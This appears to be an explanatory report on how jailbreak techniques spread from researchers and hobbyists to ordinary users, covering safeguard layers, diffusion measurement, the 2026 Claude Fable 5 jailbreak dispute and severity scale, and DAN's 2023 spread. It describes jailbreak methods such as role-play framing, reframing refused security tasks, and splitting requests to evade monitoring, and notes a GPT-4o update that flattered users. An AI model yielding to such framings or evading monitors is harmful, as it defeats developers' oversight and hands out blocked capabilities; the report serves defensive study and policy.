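# How jailbreak techniques spread from researchers to ordinary users

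## What jailbreaks are and how a technique reaches other people

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The technique is usually a piece of text worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse, though other jailbreaks alter the model itself. People have swapped jailbreak prompts online since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), named after a much-copied early prompt known as DAN, found 1,405 of them in about a year, nearly all on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites.

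How much harm a jailbreak technique can do depends partly on how many people can get it. A model that anybody can jailbreak with a paragraph from a forum poses a different problem for its developer than one that takes a specialist months to jailbreak. A draft severity scale that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026 includes a score for discoverability, meaning how easily someone who wants to misuse a model can find the technique or get it from someone else. The argument that a jailbreak is less severe because few people can find or obtain it (the low-discoverability defence) is only as reliable as our knowledge of how techniques spread.

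### The safeguards around a chatbot

Developers stack several safeguards because each one fails some of the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, gives a typical list: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of misuse. Anthropic's list adds access controls.

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, some of it about weapons and hacking, so its refusals have to come from later training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate well. Developers also collect known jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. But developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,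 an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A jailbreak gets past refusal training by putting the request in a form that the examples did not cover.

Role-play is the easiest form to picture. A library's chatbot, for example, might have learned never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a reader asks who the murderer was, it politely refuses. The reader then asks it to play the retired inspector telling his grandchildren about the case, and the chatbot names the murderer. The reader wanted the same fact both times, but the second request looks like a request for a story, and the model has had a lot of training in telling stories and very little in refusing to tell them.

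Jailbreaks come in many other families. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of security tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. The building blocks include false claims of authority, documents with gaps for the model to fill, and requests in code or translation.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A story that works on the model may still fail, because the request and the answer must also look innocent to the classifier. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. To allow for error, developers also block many harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and it leads to needless refusals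 for legitimate users.

Account controls let a developer decide who may ask for what. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it also trained the model to apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Clever wording does little against these controls, so a restricted user needs a different account.

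Monitoring mostly happens after the model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal. A developer can close the accounts it catches. A jailbreak that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces gives these systems less evidence to detect. A user who doesn't disguise the task this way may well get the answer but lose the account, and the developer may have a copy of the prompt.

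Reports of a jailbreak often concern only one of these layers. OpenAI's refusal rates in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, measure the behavior of the models themselves, but in ordinary service both models also have classifiers behind them. The distinction between layers also leads to disputes over what counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker claimed to have gotten useful information about chemistry and explosives from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards.

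### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading developers' models, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps yielding accurate, harmful information over many exchanges, which is different from getting a model to say something toxic once. Because a universal jailbreak is useful to people with many different aims, it is more worth sharing or turning into a product than a narrow one, which is useful only to people who want the behaviour it unblocks.

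Researchers measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when they apply the jailbreak. If a model answers 40 of 50 forbidden questions, the rate is 0.8. By Anthropic's figures, a model would answer 43 of the 50 questions without the company's classifiers and about two with them.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks. So the jailbreak in the example would qualify if all 50 questions were about explosives, even if it failed in the other four fields. By that fairly generous standard, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

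Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, took 198 prompts from online communities, altered each in 71 ways and tried the results on nine models. Only 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. An average over that many alterations, most of which fail, can easily hide a few prompts that work nearly every time. Retrying also raises a user's chance of success. If a jailbreak works on one try in ten and the tries are independent, a user who makes ten tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

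### Five stages between finder and user

A technique may pass through five stages on its way from the person who finds it to the people who use it.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds that a technique works | Academic or hobbyist | Often nothing public |
| Publication | The finder shows it to others | Academic or hobbyist | A dated paper or post |
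| Copying | Other people repost, reword and collect it | Hobbyists and forum moderators | Reposts and variants |
| Packaging | Someone makes it usable without understanding | Tool builder or seller | Templates, code, advertisements |
| Use | Someone applies it to get an answer | User | Chat logs |

In Shen and colleagues' data, 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts did so only once. Moderators make jailbreaks easy for newcomers to find by giving them their own tag or channel, and Shen and colleagues used those tags to locate prompts. Packaging then removes the need for skill. With a template, the user only has to fill in the question. A program fills it in for them, and a paid service hides the technique altogether. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts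 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

The order can vary. An academic who releases code along with a paper publishes and packages the technique on the same day. A seller has good reason to skip publication, since customers can get a public technique for free and developers can block it. Many people who find a technique presumably use it and tell nobody. Someone else can also rediscover the same technique independently.

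Nor do ideas travel only from researchers outwards. Timm and colleagues drew their building blocks from published papers and code, but also from social media, forums and chat servers. Gasmi and colleagues point out that users had discussed and refined DAN across several platforms well before academics or companies analysed it formally. (They also give a diagram of a jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, on to Discord and Twitter, and finally to a mass audience on Reddit. It is a hypothetical example, and nobody should cite it as an observed route.)

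### Measuring the spread

The simplest evidence is the date a prompt first appears. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used archived snapshots of Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on prompts, and treated a prompt's first appearance there as the day it became known to others. The archive had no snapshots for some days, so a prompt could have been on the site for a while before the first snapshot that includes it. Even an exact posting date would not show when the technique was discovered, since whoever found it may have been using it for months before it was posted.

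Counts of variants give some idea of how much people copy and rework a technique. Gasmi and colleagues collected 352 candidates between January and May 2025, then dropped unreadable files and merged near-duplicates to arrive at their 198 prompts. The total depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one. We also can't tell from similarity alone whether one person copied another or both made the same discovery separately. A prompt posted only once may have had a handful of readers or a hundred thousand. Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, as Shen and colleagues note, so a prompt's absence from later records there is no evidence that people had stopped using it.

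Chat logs come closest to showing actual use. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from public collections. They classed 36,288 as successful jailbreaks because automatic toxicity scores for both the user's messages and the model's replies passed a threshold. They reasonably judged by outcomes because intent is hard to measure, but a polite jailbreak that yields calm, dangerous instructions can therefore pass as a normal conversation, while an exchange of obscenities with no technique behind it counts as a jailbreak. The figure is not an estimate of how many people use shared jailbreaks. Developers have far fuller logs, but they vary widely in how much they disclose about their monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

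Interviews can reveal things that logs don't contain, such as who taught whom. But they depend on the few people willing to talk, and those with the most serious aims have the most reason to keep quiet. In market monitoring, researchers follow what sellers advertise on criminal forums. The advertisements show what people hope to sell, but researchers can learn little from them about how many people bought it or whether it works.

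All of these methods measure private sharing poorly. Discord servers admit people by invitation, and Shen and colleagues found theirs through a public directory, by inspecting the twenty largest servers that matched the word "ChatGPT". Gasmi and colleagues used only public servers. Neither collection includes direct messages, closed groups or in-person lessons. This is probably the most serious gap for the low-discoverability defence, because it leads only to underestimates. A technique that nobody has posted publicly looks rare whether one person knows it or a thousand do. The gap can also make publication look like the start of a technique's spread when it came late in that spread.

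### Repairing hosted and open-weight models

How a developer can respond to a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so one change applies to every user. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that the problem is that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. After one report about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

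A fix of this kind can block a particular prompt without blocking the mechanism behind it. Timm and colleagues expected that developers had already patched the exact wordings in circulation but that the mechanism would still work in new words, so they mostly rebuilt public techniques instead of copying the prompts. The mechanism did still work against two of the four main models they tested. Any figure for time to fix, the interval between a developer learning of a jailbreak and blocking it in the deployed model, therefore needs a note on whether the developer blocked a prompt or the mechanism behind it.

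An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, loses most of these layers of protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs a copy can switch off any external filter, and that nobody can monitor all the copies centrally. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but users can remove its effects with further training, and thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. A modified copy comes jailbroken, so its users need no special prompt. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's work on such a copy can serve many users.

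A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When an update to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o model turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company returned to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk from frontier models among well-resourced groups.

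## Claude Fable 5 and the argument that hard-to-find jailbreaks are less severe

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, which it could do at once because the model is hosted. The US government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign users after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, while the government thought it threatened national security, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale that scores jailbreaks partly on how hard they are to find, with harder-to-find ones counted as less severe.

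### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Before that week only about 200 organisations had access to a Mythos model, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*.

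Fable 5 was for everyone else. When its classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing the model before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

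Arms Cyber dates the first public claim of a jailbreak to the next day, 10 June. It came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hobbyist known for jailbreaking AI models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny credited a method using several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

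Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak, partly on the basis of the examples. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, which could have an innocent explanation, since Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers block. The rest, according to Anthropic, contained only general information that anyone could look up. The company accepted that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but called this an old weakness of nearly all language models. By contrast, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Pliny's screenshots are decent evidence that the refusal training failed, but much weaker evidence about the classifiers. Anthropic says that a wider review of recent use found no case of dangerous content getting past its safeguards, but outsiders can't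 check its logs.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a separate finding, which it reportedly shared with the company first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* has the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

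The government's written order, issued under export-control powers, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

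### Two readings of the Amazon report

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers asked several Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, so the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming work and turned the output into scripts for testing patches, by hand and in several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

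Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic tested the same tasks on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration, so an attacker who wanted those results didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, practically no leading developer could release a new model.

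The government's side is harder to assess because the order gave no details. According to CNAS, officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were not above the bar Mythos had set. Someone familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and accused the company of dismissing the finding as isolated. The government seems to have worried more about the model behind the safeguards than about the particular flaws in Amazon's test. Fable 5 was safe to release only if its safeguards blocked access to its Mythos-level abilities, and a change of wording had gotten past them.

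Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might unlock. Amazon's test could not settle that either, because it used code with known or planted flaws, which shows whether a model will look for flaws but not whether it would find ones that no other model can. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about what Amazon found, but nobody has shown whether the government's wider fear was justified.

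The suspension ended after Anthropic negotiated for weeks with the White House and the Commerce Department, according to CyberScoop. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. By 30 June Anthropic had trained its new classifier against the reported technique. The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look proactively for security risks in the models and to notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

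### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined its severity scale when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft a few days later. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks and has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

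A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
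| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Specialist knowledge needed | Widely known and available online |

Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that speeds up professionals. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, and is scored from the point where the attacker already has the technique.

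The fuller draft has a more exact rule for discoverability. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique that is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gives 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work and/or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Techniques that testers could find with standard effort fall in between, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

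The sum of the four scores determines the level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is possible soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed ones. But if the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public it is.

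In Anthropic's worked examples, a jailbreak's severity depends heavily on capability gain. Three of the examples concern Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have been serious at that time, when no other tool could find it, but would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. Mitchell describes two more examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

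Anthropic's own test results would also put the Amazon jailbreak at or near CJS-0, where its discoverability would hardly matter. If the government had been right about the capability gain, the discoverability score would matter much more, and the rule would support two opposite answers. A trusted reporter had passed the technique on in confidence, which points to a score of 0, but it was also a simple change of wording that a programmer could discover by accident, which points to the full score.

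The "and/or" in the rule causes another problem. If someone spends months finding a jailbreak and then quietly sells it to ten criminals, the rule, read literally, gives that jailbreak 0 because it took months of specialist work, even though attackers already have it. Assessors who knew about the sale would presumably raise the level. CNAS proposes its own axes, and one of them, diffusion, handles this case better. It measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, from a single sophisticated team, through groups that share methods among themselves, to open publication. It also treats publishing a ready prompt as a step beyond publishing the technique.

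### One jailbreak scored twice

Secrecy can greatly change a jailbreak's severity level, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher spends four months on a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attacks on several kinds of software flaw. The attacks would save an expert a lot of time, but the technique takes careful prompting and often fails. She reports it only to the developer. Weeks later, before the developer has fixed it, a former colleague posts the technique on a public forum.

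To keep the arithmetic simple, let every axis run from 0 to 4, and let totals of 1 to 4 be Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. (These bands are made up for the example and are not Anthropic's.)

| Axis | While confidential | On the day of posting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth of capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
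| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Level | Medium | High |

The jailbreak moves up one level. A four-point change always does this when the bands are four points wide, and could move it up two levels if they were narrower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last, so the forum post makes the jailbreak several times more serious in a day, although neither the technique nor the model has changed.

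If the colleague's post includes a template that works on the first try, the score for ease of weaponization also rises from 2 to 4. This brings the total to 13, which is Critical.

### Four conditions for the defence

The best argument for counting discoverability at all is that no model resists every jailbreak, so knowing that one exists is of little use without knowing how hard it is to find. Anthropic says that complete resistance is probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can block every adversarial prompt.

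A jailbreak also does no harm until somebody who wants to misuse the model has it. If finding it takes months of work, few such people will succeed, and those who try will send the developer many suspicious requests. Anthropic planned for this with Fable 5 by trying to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to produce and by keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. A developer with limited staff also has to choose what to fix first. If two jailbreaks are otherwise equal, but one is in a confidential report and the other is on a public forum, it should start with the one on the forum.

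This is a good argument, especially for harms that grow with the number of people who misuse a model, such as fraud or petty hacking. It is much less reassuring where one capable group could do enormous damage, because such a group may well have the specialists and the months needed to find a jailbreak.

Even for the more ordinary harms, the defence holds for a particular jailbreak only if the finder keeps it secret, others do not rediscover it, using it takes skill, and the developer fixes it before it spreads. Secrecy and a lack of rediscovery limit how many people have the technique, the need for skill limits how many of them can use it, and a fix limits how long it works.

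**The finder keeps it secret.** The Amazon finding did not stay secret for long. Anthropic described the gist of the technique in its public statement on the day of the order, and by 22 June Willison's readers could see Moussouris's more detailed account. The details came out because respectable organisations were arguing about whether they mattered. Fable 5 was offline by then, so readers could not try the technique on it, but a developer can't count on that. Bug bounties and confidentiality agreements give finders reasons to keep quiet, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that many of the agreements are far too broad. One could test this condition by checking how many jailbreaks that began as secrets became public, and how soon.

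The argument assumes that others do not rediscover the jailbreak, but a finder's silence does not stop them from doing so. According to CNAS, officials received reports of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, all within days of Fable 5's release. If those companies worked separately and found the same technique, they rediscovered it remarkably quickly. But they may have found different techniques or heard about Amazon's, and Axios reports only that they called. Dated discoveries by people who had no contact with each other would be better evidence. The assumption is more plausible for a jailbreak that took months of specialised work than for a simple rewording.

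The researchers at Amazon needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working scripts, so someone who had only read about the technique might have been unable to use it. The need for skill therefore offers some protection after a technique becomes public, but only until one skilled person packages it for others. A low score for ease of weaponization is most reliable when the difficult part is hard to automate. The test of this protection is whether people can use a technique successfully without understanding it.

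**The developer fixes it before it spreads.** Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks of the Amazon report, but the model was offline for nearly all of that time. Developers will have to fix most jailbreaks while people are using the model. The severity score can affect how long this takes, because Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity and promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately only for the most severe class. A confidential jailbreak that gets a lower level may therefore take longer to fix, and it would have to stay secret for longer. The condition fails for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies. For hosted models, one can compare how long a fix takes with how long the technique takes to reach other users.

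### A score for a single moment

An obvious objection to the discoverability score is that it describes a jailbreak only on the day of the assessment. Capability gain can fall over time, as it did in the Log4Shell example, because the tools available to everyone improve. Discoverability mostly rises, because people do not unlearn a technique and posts have usually been copied before a moderator deletes them. A confidential jailbreak's score of 0 can only stay the same or rise, so a developer who relies on it is planning for the best case.

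Anthropic would probably reply that the scale is for triage. It offers the scale as a way to sort new findings by urgency and tell governments roughly how serious they are, and it accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect. What to fix first depends on the present situation. If a technique becomes public, assessors can score it again, and the Log4Shell examples show that Anthropic expects a jailbreak's level to change over time.

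That reply is reasonable when the spread is visible. A developer will probably notice a prompt with thousands of upvotes on Reddit and can raise its severity level the same day. But the developer may never hear about a prompt that circulates in a closed group, and its score then stays the same. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, is doubtful about revision for another reason. Software companies have had severity scores for nearly two decades, and most organisations never did the extra work of adjusting them to their own circumstances. The newsletter argues that severity scores are useful only alongside other evidence, above all evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. For jailbreaks, much of that evidence is in the developer's logs.

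The newsletter also questions whether companies should own the scale that grades their own models, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. This matters particularly for discoverability. An outsider who has the technique can measure capability gain by trying the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did, but it is much harder to check whether a reporter is trustworthy or whether four other people have already reported the same thing. Still, publishing the rule is an improvement on the opaque rubrics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about.

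Developers could address much of the objection by giving every confidential jailbreak two severity ratings, one for now and one for if it became public. The jailbreak in the invented example would be rated "Medium, High if public". A government official reading that would know how much the lower rating depended on the jailbreak staying secret, and could ask who else knew about it.

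## DAN and the prompt-sharing sites of 2023

The best-measured spread of jailbreaks happened in ChatGPT's first year, when people who found a technique often posted it straight away. The most famous, DAN, was a prompt that told ChatGPT to role-play as an AI that could "do anything now". Ordinary users devised it and reworded it whenever it stopped working.

### DAN's first weeks on Reddit

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By 4 December, Willison had seen people use the word "jailbreaking" for persuading it to break its rules. A 22-year-old engineering student, who gave reporters only the name Walker, was among those trying. He had been reading a subreddit (a Reddit forum) where users made ChatGPT play evil characters, and he wanted a neutral one that would just ignore its restrictions. According to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), his prompt took about an hour and a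 half of testing.

Walker's post rose to the top of the subreddit, but within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023). They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results under new version numbers. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the first guide to DAN to 15 December 2022 (and credits a user other than Walker), version 2.0 to the next day, 3.0 to 9 January and 5.0 to 4 February. A tweet about version 5.0 on 5 February got almost 7,300 likes in a day.

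DAN therefore took about seven weeks to spread from one forum to a mass audience. The Post attributes the delay to ChatGPT not yet being widely known in December, and secrecy played no part in it.

The low-discoverability defence needs finders who keep quiet, and these finders were competing for readers. SessionGloomy, the pseudonymous author of version 5.0, told Getahun that the aim was to see whether the filters would give way and "how popular my post would get" beside those of other DAN makers. (The same user was also working on a jailbreak so "extreme" that it might never come out, so there were limits, unless that was part of the advertising.)

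OpenAI also benefited somewhat from the publicity. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, although it might warn, suspend or ban those who kept breaking its rules.

### A year of prompts in 131 families

Shen and colleagues identified their 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They collected the prompts from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. To check the labels, three people independently sorted a random sample into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

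People rarely copy a jailbreak exactly, so Shen and colleagues needed a rule for when two prompts were versions of the same jailbreak. They compared every pair using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another ("cat" to "cart" takes one). They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 of the 986,310 possible links. They then used an algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest, and got 131 families. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140, so the total does not depend much on the choice of algorithm.

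These families group prompts by wording, however. Someone who had Walker's idea independently, or who copied his prompt and rewrote most of it, would start a new family. The study therefore measures how fast texts spread, and the ideas behind them may have spread faster.

About 91% of the families were small. On average, they differed from the large ones as follows.

| | Small families | Large families |
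|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the family | Fewer than nine | Nine or more |
| Sources it appeared on | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts that shared it | 2 | 24 |
| Time it kept circulating | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works, so an effective prompt gains variants while the others soon disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, then the main model behind ChatGPT, prompts from the large families had an average attack success rate of 0.685, compared with 0.644 for a sample of 129 prompts from the small families. Sixteen of those 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and eight of the sixteen came from Discord. Many obscure prompts worked as well as the famous ones, so luck and the place of first posting may have mattered about as much as quality.

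Most accounts shared only one jailbreak, but 28 of the 803 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, shared about 250 prompts, or 18% of all those collected. The most prolific was a Discord account that refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and quickly moved them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A developer could have followed all 28 accounts with little effort, but would still have missed more than four-fifths of the prompts.

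### From Reddit and Discord to the websites

The earliest DAN prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection was posted on 8 January 2023, on a smaller subreddit for sharing prompts. Variants appeared on other subreddits and on Discord from 9 February. Most of this month-long gap is probably an artefact, because DAN had been on the main ChatGPT subreddit since December. The collection's prompts from that subreddit begin only in February, perhaps because the researchers searched by tag and the early posts had none. The January prompt, which they recorded as DAN's starting point, was therefore already a copy. Going by Know Your Meme's date, DAN took at most 24 days to spread from the main subreddit to the smaller one.

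Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. That average covers only the jailbreak families that reached a website. It excludes any still confined to Discord when data collection ended, so 23 days is too short an estimate for jailbreaks in general.

Families that began on Discord spread more slowly. The slowest example Shen and colleagues give, which they call "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. This seems to have been deliberate, since members asked each other in Discord comments not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected.

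This is the best evidence from 2023 that a group of users can keep a jailbreak quiet, though they only delayed its spread by about three and a half months, compared with the usual three weeks. It was never very secret, because Shen and colleagues read it on a server they found through a public directory, and an OpenAI employee could have done the same. The family's first prompt is from 3 April, so it must have reached Reddit around 23 August, and its last new prompt is from 9 September. Publicity may have gotten it blocked within weeks, but users may equally have lost interest.

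### Votes and ready-made chatbots

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, created Jailbreak Chat. He gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, and visitors could add their own and vote on whether they worked. He also repaired prompts. Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch* describes one that he found on a blog and reworked for GPT-4. The simple role-plays that had worked on GPT-3.5 mostly failed on GPT-4.

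Jailbreak Chat ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, so a newcomer could start at the top of the list. On Reddit and Discord, a newcomer had to read the comments, where users often discussed whether a prompt worked at all, to find a good one.

The votes are also the nearest thing to a record of when each jailbreak was popular. *JailbreaksOverTime* took vote counts from 188 archived snapshots covering 76 prompts. It treated each prompt as known from the day it received the most net votes, which may be well after it was posted. It then simulated novices, who chose prompts in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users, who chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. Ten simulated choices a day, half by each group, gave 3,000 jailbreaks over ten months, and the researchers added about 900 from Shen and colleagues' data.

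The mix of jailbreak prompts in the simulation changed slowly. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, and weekly retraining almost eliminated this decline in accuracy. This is encouraging for developers, since a defence against last month's popular prompts would have stopped nearly all of this month's. But some of the slowness comes from the simulation's design, because votes accumulate and so the simulated novices keep choosing older prompts, and from Jailbreak Chat having stopped updating after May. Nobody has checked whether real users chose prompts this way.

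FlowGPT, which opened in February 2023 as a place to share prompts, went further by packaging them as apps. The Express Tribune describes a marketplace of chatbot apps with a recommendation feed, where each app shows how many times people have used it and which model to run it on, and creators can earn tips. If an app contains a jailbreak, users can start chatting without copying it or even knowing it is there.

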